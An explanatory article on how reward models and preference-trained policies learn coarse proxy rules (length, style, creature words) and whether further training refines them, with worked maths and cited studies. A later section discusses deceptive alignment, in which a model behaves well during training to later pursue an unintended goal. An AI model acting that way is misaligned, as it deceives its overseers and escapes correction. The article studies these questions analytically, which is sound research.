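# Coarse-to-fine generalisation in reward models and preference-trained policies

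## Reward models, preference training, and coarse and fine rules

Developers commonly finish training a language model with human judgements of which of two answers is better. The resulting models often follow broader rules than their trainers intended, such as "longer is better" or "refuse whatever mentions killing". Coarse-to-fine generalisation is the idea that models learn these broad rules early, and that further training divides them into narrower rules closer to the intended ones. The name does not refer to a single school or theory. A broad rule might instead be a habit that training never removes, or something models move towards over long training.

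OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents one such rule. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI compared outputs on the same task with and without creature words, and found that a reward signal designed to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI applied that reward only under the Nerdy instructions, yet creature words grew by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without those instructions. The model still used "goblin" far more often in Nerdy responses, which made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of the uses, nearly eighty times as many per response as in other responses. OpenAI describes the source as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, without tying it to human comparisons, and adds that model outputs reused in later supervised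 fine-tuning may have spread the habit. The case is therefore good evidence that a habit rewarded under one condition can spread beyond it, but weaker evidence about preference training.

### How preference pairs train a reward model

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which one a judge preferred. The standard method for using such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the version used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Labellers first wrote example answers, and a pretrained GPT-3 model learned to imitate them. Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a separate model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. Finally, the developers trained the first model, known as the policy, to produce responses that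 the reward model scored highly.

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. To connect these numbers with choices, developers most often use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any gap between two scores into a number between 0 and 1: a gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1.05 gives 74%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the loss

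$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset of pairs, $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the preferred and rejected responses, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Only these differences matter, so a score has no meaning by itself. Training weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y^-) - r_\phi(x,y^+))$, which is 0.9 when the model scores the rejected response 2.2 higher than the preferred one and 0.1 when it scores the preferred response higher by the same amount.

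A preference label records which response won but not why, so a reward model can learn a coarse rule that fits the labels. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that if most winning responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, training can increase the weight given to detail or politeness on all prompts, even those where neither matters. In mathematics, where checking an answer is hard, a reward model may instead score responses by how much worked detail they contain.

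The labels are human judgements, so they can be wrong or inconsistent. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that Bradley–Terry also assumes consistent rankings, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A will usually beat C. But people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### From scores to a policy

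With the reward model in place, the developers train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability to every possible response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this step. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies differ. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from $\pi_\theta$, and it is zero when the policies are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are reliable.

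Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy reweights the reference policy by the exponentiated reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy, $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

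$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with the policy's own log-ratios in place of scores. The policy can therefore learn a coarse rule directly from preference pairs that support it. According to Raheja and Pochhi, DPO overfits more easily than RLHF because it enforces its equivalent of the KL penalty only at the final optimum, while RLHF applies the penalty at every update.

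In RLHF, the reward model can learn a wrong rule, and the policy can learn one even when the reward is right. The standard example of the policy going wrong comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, without preference data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how agents in the video game CoinRun confused running to the right with getting the coin, because the coin was always at the right end of the level.

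### Coarse rules, conflict pairs and refinement

A coarse rule treats cases the same way when the intended rule would separate them. For example, "refuse whatever mentions killing" covers both a question about killing a frozen computer process and one about killing a neighbour. Over-generalisation is applying a learned rule to cases that the intended rule excludes, such as the frozen process. Many coarse rules rely on a proxy, a feature that in the training data correlates with what the trainers want but is not the same thing. Length, for instance, often correlates with thoroughness.

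On most training pairs a proxy and the intended rule favour the same response. Only conflict pairs, on which they favour different responses, can distinguish the two rules. RM-Bench, a public test for reward models, includes pairs on which style and correctness conflict. It starts from pairs of a correct and an incorrect response, which a language model rewrote in plainer styles so that every response has a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. In the Easy split the correct response has the richer style, in the Normal split the styles match, and in the Hard split the incorrect response has the richer style. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model on a public preference dataset, starting from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It picked the correct response in 87.6% of Easy pairs, 70.6% of Normal pairs and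 42.4% of Hard pairs, where chance would give 50%. The Normal result shows that the model had also learned something about correctness, but style outweighed it when the two favoured different responses.

Refinement occurs when a model starts to distinguish cases it had treated alike. Suppose a policy refuses 90% of questions about frozen processes and 90% of questions about neighbours. If further training lowers both rates to 50%, the policy has become more permissive but no better at telling the two kinds of question apart. With refinement, refusals would fall for questions about frozen processes and stay high for questions about neighbours. These two outcomes can't be told apart from the average refusal rate alone.

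### An example with 1,000 pairs

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 pairs, each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer, of different lengths. The correct answer is longer in 800 pairs and shorter in 200. Judges prefer the correct answer 90% of the time in both groups.

| | Judges preferred the correct answer | Judges preferred the incorrect answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is longer | 720 | 80 | 800 |
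| Correct answer is shorter (conflict pairs) | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

"Prefer the correct" predicts 720 + 180 = 900 labels, or 90%, while "prefer the longer" predicts 720 + 20 = 740, or 74%. The two rules pick the same answer on all 800 pairs in the first row, so only the 200 conflict pairs help to choose between them, and these account for the whole difference of 160 labels.

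These judges choose the correct answer equally often whether it is long or short, and a Bradley–Terry model that could use both features would fit the table best with a score gap of 2.2 for correctness and zero for length. A model that could use only length would still do fairly well. Its best average loss is 0.573, against 0.693 for guessing and 0.325 for a model that uses correctness, so length alone gives about a third of the possible improvement. Length predicts the labels better here than in real data. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that "prefer the longer" matched between 55.7% and 63.1% of labels in three datasets.

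### Over-optimisation and memorising

Two other failures can be mistaken for over-generalisation. One is over-optimisation, which means raising the reward model's score past the point where real quality stops rising. To measure it, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then optimised against the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. When they sampled many responses and kept the one the smaller model scored highest, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above). The peak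 is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

This kind of ceiling can arise without a coarse rule. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a model in which every response has an independent random quality, so there are no shared features from which to form a rule. The achievable gain still grows only as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore raises the useful KL divergence by only a fixed amount. Conversely, the reward model of Wang and colleagues failed on the Hard split even though no policy had been optimised against it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement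 Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats misgeneralisation and over-optimisation as separate problems. A reward model can misgeneralise even from correctly labelled data, and strong optimisation then exploits any errors it has.

Memorising is closer to the opposite of over-generalisation, because what the model learns about a training pair does not carry over to new pairs. *Command A* (2025), a paper on a commercial language model, reports that its reward models memorised heavily and that their performance collapsed on a second pass through the same data. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained one small reward model separately on 25 random subsets of the data. They measured memorisation of each pair as the model's average probability of choosing correctly when the pair was in the training data, minus the same average when it was not. Their reward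 models memorised mostly easy pairs, on which the user's preference was strong. On unseen pairs, the models relied too heavily on length and on whether the response complied with the request.

A held-out test exposes memorising but can miss a coarse rule, because new pairs from the same source carry the same correlation. The rule "prefer the longer" would also score about 74% on a thousand new pairs. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes an example with a simulated robot that feeds a patient. The reward model learned from 52,326 preference pairs and ordered 97.6% of test pairs correctly. But nearly all the training movements approached the mouth from the front, and the model had learned to use the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance. It therefore gave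 a spoon behind the patient's head a higher reward than a spoon at the lips. Optimising this reward led the robot to positions where the rule was wrong, and the resulting policy succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward.

### Three views of what training does to a coarse rule

One view is that a model learns coarse rules first because they account for most of the data simply, and then refines them by correcting the remaining errors. Another is that early proxies persist, because a model that already predicts most labels gets little further training signal towards the intended rule. A third is that longer training leads to broader rules, as a model moves from many narrow habits to a single disposition that covers them all.

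The disagreement is about whether the 200 conflict pairs still change the model once it has fitted the other 800, and whether that change makes the model distinguish between cases or only shifts its behaviour across all of them. Reward models and policies may also differ here, because a reward model learns from a fixed set of pairs while an RLHF policy keeps producing new responses for that reward model to score.

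## The view that coarse rules come first and are then refined

On this view, a coarse rule is an unfinished version of the intended one. Training by gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its error, and the model learns the broad rule first and the finer distinction later. If the view is right, a reward model that scores longer answers higher may only need more training on cases where the longer answer is worse.

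The clearest mathematical support comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018). They wanted to explain why children and neural networks both tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones. Their network is trained by supervised learning on correct answers, not preference pairs.

### How a deep linear network learns

The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as whether it can fly. It has two layers of weights, the matrices $W^1$ and $W^2$, and its prediction for an input $x$ is $\hat{y} = W^2 W^1 x$. A single matrix could produce the same predictions, so the second layer affects only how the network learns. Training changes both layers in the direction that most reduces the squared error.

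The matrix $\Sigma^{yx}$ records which properties go with which items. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into a sum of simpler patterns called modes:

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^\alpha (v^{\alpha})^T$$

In each mode, the vector $v^\alpha$ places every item along one dimension, such as animal versus plant. The vector $u^\alpha$ gives the properties that go with each end, such as moving for animals and having roots for plants. The singular value $s_\alpha$ measures how much of the data the mode explains.

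If the weights start small and random and the inputs are uncorrelated, the network learns each mode almost independently of the others. Let $a(t)$ be the strength of one mode in the network's predictions at time $t$. It starts at a small value $a_0$ and moves towards $s$ according to

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets the time scale. The factor $(s-a)$ is the remaining error. The factor $a$ appears because there are two layers: the gradient for each layer includes the weights of the other, so neither layer changes much while both are small. The solution is

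$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

This is an S-shaped curve, with a long flat start, a rapid rise and a levelling off at $s$. The singular value appears in the exponent, so a stronger mode grows much faster. Starting from a small strength $\epsilon$, a mode comes within $\epsilon$ of its final value after a time of about

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

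Doubling the singular value therefore almost halves the learning time. In a network with only one layer, the modes instead follow $\tau\, db/dt = s - b$. The learning time is then $\tau\ln(s/\epsilon)$, which barely depends on $s$, so the network learns broad and fine distinctions at about the same time.

### Plant or animal, then bird or fish

Saxe and colleagues illustrate the theory with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property. Only the animals can move, only the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals.

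Counting shared properties gives the singular values. The canary has three properties, of which it shares two with the salmon and one with each plant. The animal–plant mode groups the canary with the salmon and separates them from the two plants, so its squared singular value is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The bird–fish mode separates the canary from the salmon and excludes the plants, which gives 3 − 2 = 1. The tree–flower mode has the same value. A shared mode groups all four items together, which gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. Up to a common scale factor, the singular values are therefore 2.65 for the shared mode, 1.73 for animal–plant, and 1 for the two finest distinctions. If every mode starts with a strength of 0.001, the network needs about 3.0$\tau$, 4.3$\tau$ and 6.9$\tau$ to learn them, in that order.

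The same counting explains why broad distinctions usually have larger singular values. A broad distinction draws on more items, and items on the same side of it resemble each other. In this four-item case, the animal–plant mode is stronger whenever two animals (or two plants) share more properties with each other than with items from the other group. Saxe and colleagues found the same pattern in larger hierarchies, generated by passing features down an evolutionary tree with a small chance of change at each branch. They also constructed exceptions in which categories lower in the hierarchy differ enough from each other to have the larger singular values, so the network learns them first.

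The network over-generalises between learning one distinction and learning the next. The formulas above give these predictions for "can fly", where 1 means that the item has the property and 0 means that it does not:

| Time | Canary | Salmon | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6$\tau$ | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 2.5$\tau$ | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| End of training | 1 | 0 | 0 |

By 2.5$\tau$ the network has learned 77% of the animal–plant mode but only 13% of the bird–fish mode. It associates flying with being an animal, and it applies this to the salmon. The prediction for the salmon gets worse between 1.6$\tau$ and 2.5$\tau$ even though the total error falls. Saxe and colleagues call these temporary mistakes illusory correlations, and they prove that a one-layer network never makes them.

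The network also generalises a new fact more widely if it learns the fact early in training. Suppose someone teaches it a new property of canaries by adjusting only the weights that lead to that property. The network then extends the property to other items according to how similar their internal representations are to the canary's. At 2.5$\tau$, it would predict the property for the salmon at 0.88 of the canary's level and for the oak at 0.31. By the end of training, these figures would be 0.37 and 0.14.

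This kind of refinement keeps the broad distinction and adds a finer one. For example, a policy that refuses every question about killing might learn to distinguish killing computer processes from killing people. But a reward model that scores longer answers higher has to give length less weight, because length was never part of the intended rule.

Saxe and colleagues' equations describe a linear network, but an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network showed the same order. The network first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items from one another.

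### Length and correctness in the 1,000 pairs

The 1,000-pair example from the previous section shows how a model can learn a proxy and later drop it. The correct answer is longer in all but the 200 conflict pairs, and judges prefer the correct answer 90% of the time. Suppose a linear Bradley–Terry model with both weights starting at zero learns from these pairs by gradient flow (gradient descent with extremely small steps).

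Let $c$ be the score advantage that the model gives to the correct answer for being correct, and $\ell$ the advantage it gives to the longer answer for being longer. The correct answer leads by $c+\ell$ in the 800 agreeing pairs and by $c-\ell$ in the conflict pairs. Suppose also that the length feature has values three times as large as the correctness feature, as it might if length were much easier to detect. Tripling a feature triples the gradient on its weight, and it also triples the effect of that weight on the score. The length advantage therefore changes nine times as fast as it otherwise would:

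$$\frac{dc}{dt} = 0.8\,[0.9-\sigma(c+\ell)] + 0.2\,[0.9-\sigma(c-\ell)]$$

$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} = 9\,\big\{0.8\,[0.9-\sigma(c+\ell)] - 0.2\,[0.9-\sigma(c-\ell)]\big\}$$

Each square bracket is the gap between how often judges prefer the correct answer and how often the model expects them to. At the start, every bracket equals 0.4, so $c$ grows at a rate of 0.40 and $\ell$ at 9 × 0.24 = 2.16, which is 5.4 times as fast. Solving the equations numerically gives the following stages:

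| Stage | Time | $c$ | $\ell$ | Model's probability for the correct answer, agreeing pairs | Model's probability for the correct answer, conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Lowest point on conflict pairs | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 74% | 38% |
| Length at its peak | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 77% | 39% |
| Length and correctness equal | 3.4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 81% | 50% |
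| Late in training | 16 | 1.68 | 0.29 | 88% | 80% |
| Limit | – | 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |

The length advantage stops growing when the agreeing pairs push it up as strongly as the conflict pairs push it down. At that point, the model's probability is too low by about 0.13 on each agreeing pair and by about 0.51 on each conflict pair. The two effects balance because there are a quarter as many conflict pairs, with errors about four times as large. Both groups still push correctness upwards. As correctness explains more of the agreeing pairs, those pairs support length less, and the conflict pairs then drive the length advantage down to zero.

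This is refinement in the sense defined earlier, because the model comes to treat long correct answers differently from long incorrect ones. The model takes about ten times as long to reach 80% on the conflict pairs as its preference for length takes to peak. If training stopped at time 2, the model would appear to have a lasting preference for length.

The example is only an illustration, and its result depends on the scale of the features. If length and correctness had equal scales, the model would initially learn length at a rate of 0.24 and correctness at 0.40, and it would score the correct answer higher on conflict pairs from the first step. Saxe and colleagues' network learns broad distinctions first because it has two layers, whereas this one-layer model learns length first because the length feature is larger. Without the conflict pairs, the weight on length would not decline.

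### Colour before digits

An experiment with images produced a similar sequence. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks to sort handwritten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. They coloured 90% of the first class red and 90% of the second class green. Colour was a proxy for class, and the other 10% of images were conflict cases. The training was supervised, using correct labels rather than preference pairs.

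The network learned colour quickly at first, and the digit became the dominant feature only later. Li and colleagues say colour led early because the images varied more in colour than in digit. The difference between red and green accounted for 25.43% of the variation in the data, compared with 16.61% for the difference between the two digit classes. Colour thus had an advantage like that of the enlarged length feature in the 1,000 pairs.

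To compare the two features, they used pairs of images that matched in one feature and differed in the other. They measured reliance on the proxy by using these pairs to compare the network's mistaken reliance on colour with its mistaken reliance on digits. Adding random noise to the images increased the reliance on colour, although the noise contained no information about the class. Using smaller batches, so that each update depended on fewer images, reduced the reliance on colour.

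Li and colleagues also compared a network trained on the whole dataset at every step with one trained on random batches of 128 images. Both reached 100% accuracy on the training data. The gradients that individual images produced in the trained networks grouped the images by colour in the full-dataset network and by digit class in the small-batch network. On new images from the same distribution, the full-dataset network scored 97.10% and the small-batch network 98.06%. A rule based only on colour would score about 90%, so both networks had learned a good deal about digits. The gap in test accuracy is small, and because the test set has the same colour correlation, it is a weak way to compare how much each network relies on colour.

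Their theory treats each training image as a player in a game. An image can strengthen either the part of the network that detects colour or the part that detects digits, and it tends to repeat whichever choice reduced its error more. Under the theory's assumptions, training on the full dataset eventually leads every image to strengthen the colour part, while training on random batches leads every image to strengthen the digit part. One of these assumptions is that the network has separate parts for the two features. To test this, Li and colleagues retrained only the final layer to recognise digit class or colour, with a penalty that favoured using few neurons. Out of 32 neurons, three handled digits and one handled colour.

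The paper also describes two ways refinement can fail. A network can reduce its remaining error by memorising noise in individual images, which leaves little error to drive further learning about digits. Once the network has learned a great deal about colour, that learning can also become very hard to reverse. In simulations of the paper's equations, the digit part overtook the colour part when noise in the data was low, but remained behind when noise was high. Li and colleagues leave open whether the analysis extends beyond supervised learning.

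### What refinement requires

The first requirement is data containing conflict cases. These made up 20% of the preference pairs in the worked example and 10% of the coloured digits. They also have to be common and consistent enough for the model to detect a pattern. Saxe and colleagues derive a threshold for a network that learns categories from noisy data. Suppose that a category contains $K_o$ of the $N_o$ items and involves $K_f$ of the $N_f$ features. Items in the category have each of these features with probability $p$, and the probability everywhere else is $q$. They define the category's coherence as

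$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

If $\mathcal{C}$ is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, which is above the threshold, but a category of 30 items and 30 features has a coherence of only 0.71. Nobody has shown that this formula applies to preference data. But if a similar threshold exists there, some exceptions may be too rare or too inconsistently labelled for a reward model to learn, however long it trains.

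Training also has to last long enough, since a distinction with a small singular value takes longer to learn. Repeating the same data doesn't always work, because reward models can memorise it, as those in the Command A paper did. New conflict pairs would avoid that problem, but developers would have to collect them.

Finally, the model must be able to revise what it has learned. Saxe and colleagues' solution assumes a network that has learned almost nothing beforehand, and they note that learning can proceed very differently when the network has already learned a lot. Reward models and policies both start from pretrained language models. Pretraining may already have taught them the finer distinction, so that preference training only has to use it, or it may have taught them a strong association between the proxy and quality. In RLHF, the KL penalty also limits how far the policy can move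 from its starting point.

### Whether a model would refine its goal

Some writers on AI alignment argue that pretraining makes refinement likely even for a model's goals. Their theoretical argument concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can later pursue a goal its trainers did not intend. The argument depends on the order in which a model acquires knowledge and goals.

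Suppose the trainers want a model to follow instructions within ethical limits. A model pretrained on much of the internet already has a rough concept of this aim, including what instructions are and what people generally consider wrong. Early reward training can make that rough concept the model's goal. Because the concept is still flawed, the model sometimes receives less reward than it could have when it acts on it. Gradient descent could then correct the concept, or it could build a separate, more accurate concept of what the trainers want and leave the flawed one as the model's real goal.

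According to the argument, correcting the existing concept is much easier than forming a new one. A small correction improves the model's behaviour immediately. A new concept would help only once it was more accurate than the old one and had begun to guide the model's behaviour, so a small step towards one brings no reward. The model also has no reason to deceive anyone at this stage, because it can't distinguish its own goal from the intended one.

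The outcome changes if the model first acquires an unrelated goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If it understands training well enough, it can earn more reward by acting on its rough concept of what the trainers want than by making paperclips. Further training then improves its understanding of the trainers' aims without changing its own goal. Supporters of the argument think this is unlikely for pretrained models because they doubt an unrelated goal would match the training goal closely enough to survive until the model could plan to deceive.

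Critics of the argument ask how accurate the first concept has to be. If it must already be very close to the intended goal, a rough concept is just another proxy, and the usual reasons to expect deception still apply. A complicated goal may make this worse, because a simple proxy then has a greater advantage over it.

Another objection is that human judges have consistent biases and sometimes reward false or harmful answers, so a model that keeps correcting its goal may end up aiming for high ratings. For example, if judges of the 1,000 pairs preferred the correct answer in only 60% of the conflict pairs, the best-fitting advantages in a reward model would be 1.30 for correctness and 0.90 for length. Further training would then move the reward model towards a permanent preference for longer answers.

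The deepest disagreement is about whether a model would keep its goal open to correction. Critics suggest that this might require a goal such as "what the trainers want, whatever that turns out to mean", which could be harder for a network to represent than a fixed goal. Supporters reply that the model can do without this explicit idea if its goal refers to its best current concept of what the trainers want, because the goal will then improve as the concept does. If the critics are right, the model could keep the rough goal it formed early in training, or make it more precise in a way its trainers didn't intend.

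## The view that early proxies persist

On the second view, a proxy that a model learns early in training tends to stay. Further training of the same kind makes the model more confident in the proxy without bringing it closer to the intended rule. Supporters point to three mechanisms. First, when a proxy already predicts the labels, little error remains from which the model could learn a finer rule. Second, a policy trained to raise a reward model's score moves towards responses on which the proxy is wrong. Third, an agent's early values can influence what it experiences later, which protects those values from change.

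### The 1,000 pairs without conflict pairs

Suppose that the correct answer is longer in all 1,000 pairs of the earlier example, and that judges still prefer it 90% of the time. The length feature again has values three times as large as the correctness feature. The equations for the two score advantages become

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = 0.9-\sigma(c+\ell), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dt} = 9\,\big[0.9-\sigma(c+\ell)\big]$$

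Both advantages respond to the same error, so $\ell$ is always nine times $c$. They stop growing when the model's predicted probability that judges choose the correct answer reaches 90%, which requires $c+\ell = 2.20$. The length advantage therefore ends at 1.98 and the correctness advantage at 0.22.

On a later conflict pair, the correct answer trails by 1.76, and the model gives it a 15% chance of being preferred. Adding more training pairs like those already in the dataset doesn't change this, because the error on them is already zero. A rule based on correctness alone would fit the dataset equally well, so the model's prediction on conflict pairs depends on the relative size of the features. If the features were the same size, both advantages would be 1.10, and the model would give each answer in a conflict pair a 50% chance.

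If developers restored the original mix, with 200 conflict pairs in every 1,000, learning would restart and the length advantage would immediately begin to fall at a rate of 1.36 per unit of time. With only 10 conflict pairs in every 1,000, a model starting from zero would need about 85 units of time to give length and correctness equal weight, compared with 3.4 when there are 200. The preference for length would look permanent to a developer who stopped training before then.

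### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a similar effect in supervised learning. Once a network classifies an example correctly using one feature, that example contributes little to the gradient, so the network learns the example's other features slowly or not at all.

Pezeshki and colleagues, in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), gave a formal account. They studied the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, with the network's output in place of the gap between two scores. They split the training data into features, where feature $j$ has strength $s_j$ and the fully trained network responds to it with strength $z_j^*$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

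$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

A stronger feature can starve a weaker one, meaning that making the first stronger in the data weakens the network's final response to the second. The proof applies when the two features overlap slightly in the examples where they appear. It assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its parameters.

This competition does not arise in Saxe and colleagues' network because it uses squared error on uncorrelated inputs, so learning one distinction does not interfere with learning another.

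In a small experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points on a plane. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

They found a more realistic case in photographs of celebrities, which a network had to sort by hair colour. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs. The network was right on 94.6% of test photographs overall, but on only 40.4% in the group where it did worst.

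Their experiment with coloured digits is weaker evidence. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images, and accuracy fell to 23.7% on test images where the correlation was reversed. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0%. But the experimenters had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so colour predicted the label better than the digit did, and any learner that minimised training error would have given colour a lot of weight. In Li and colleagues' version, the digit always determined the label and eventually became the dominant feature.

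### Extreme simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found networks that ignored the finer feature completely. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the vehicles between images did not change the networks' predictions, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so it was able to learn them.

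In these images the digit always predicted the correct label, so the networks had no errors to correct. Shah and colleagues also generated data in which relying on the simple feature did cause errors. That feature could predict at most 95% of labels, while each of many complex features predicted all of them. They measured complexity by the number of straight pieces needed in a boundary between the classes. Networks of six sizes still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. When the data lacked the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

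The networks classified between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples correctly, which is more than they could have done using the simple feature alone. They had probably memorised most of the exceptions, which would have removed most of the remaining error without teaching them the rule behind it.

### What later studies confirm and limit

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, pointed out that the earlier evidence came from partly artificial datasets, where it is easy to tell what counts as a feature. They gave a general definition of simplicity bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports that when simple features are enough to classify every training example, a network can lose other features it had at the start. The network's accuracy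 on data without the usual correlation did not rise later in training.

But conflict cases can make a large difference. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) trained networks on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues. The complex half always matched the class, while the simple half matched it in 100%, 99% or 95% of training images. At 99% and 95%, the networks learned the complex half well and could classify images that contained nothing else, so one conflict case in a hundred was enough. These cases may produce a stronger signal than the exceptions in the artificial data of Shah and colleagues, because they contained a clear simple feature that pointed to the wrong class, while most of the exceptions had no clear simple feature. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) also found that networks continue to use the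 real features of objects when misleading ones are present.

Theoretical work since then has separated the question of which feature a network learns first from the question of which it keeps. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a network initially learns the proxy faster if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the proxy and the intended feature, and $\alpha$ can be read as the share of examples in which the proxy points to the right label. The original 1,000 pairs meet this condition, since 9 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 5.4 exceeds 1, yet the model later stopped relying on length, so meeting the condition does not make a proxy permanent.

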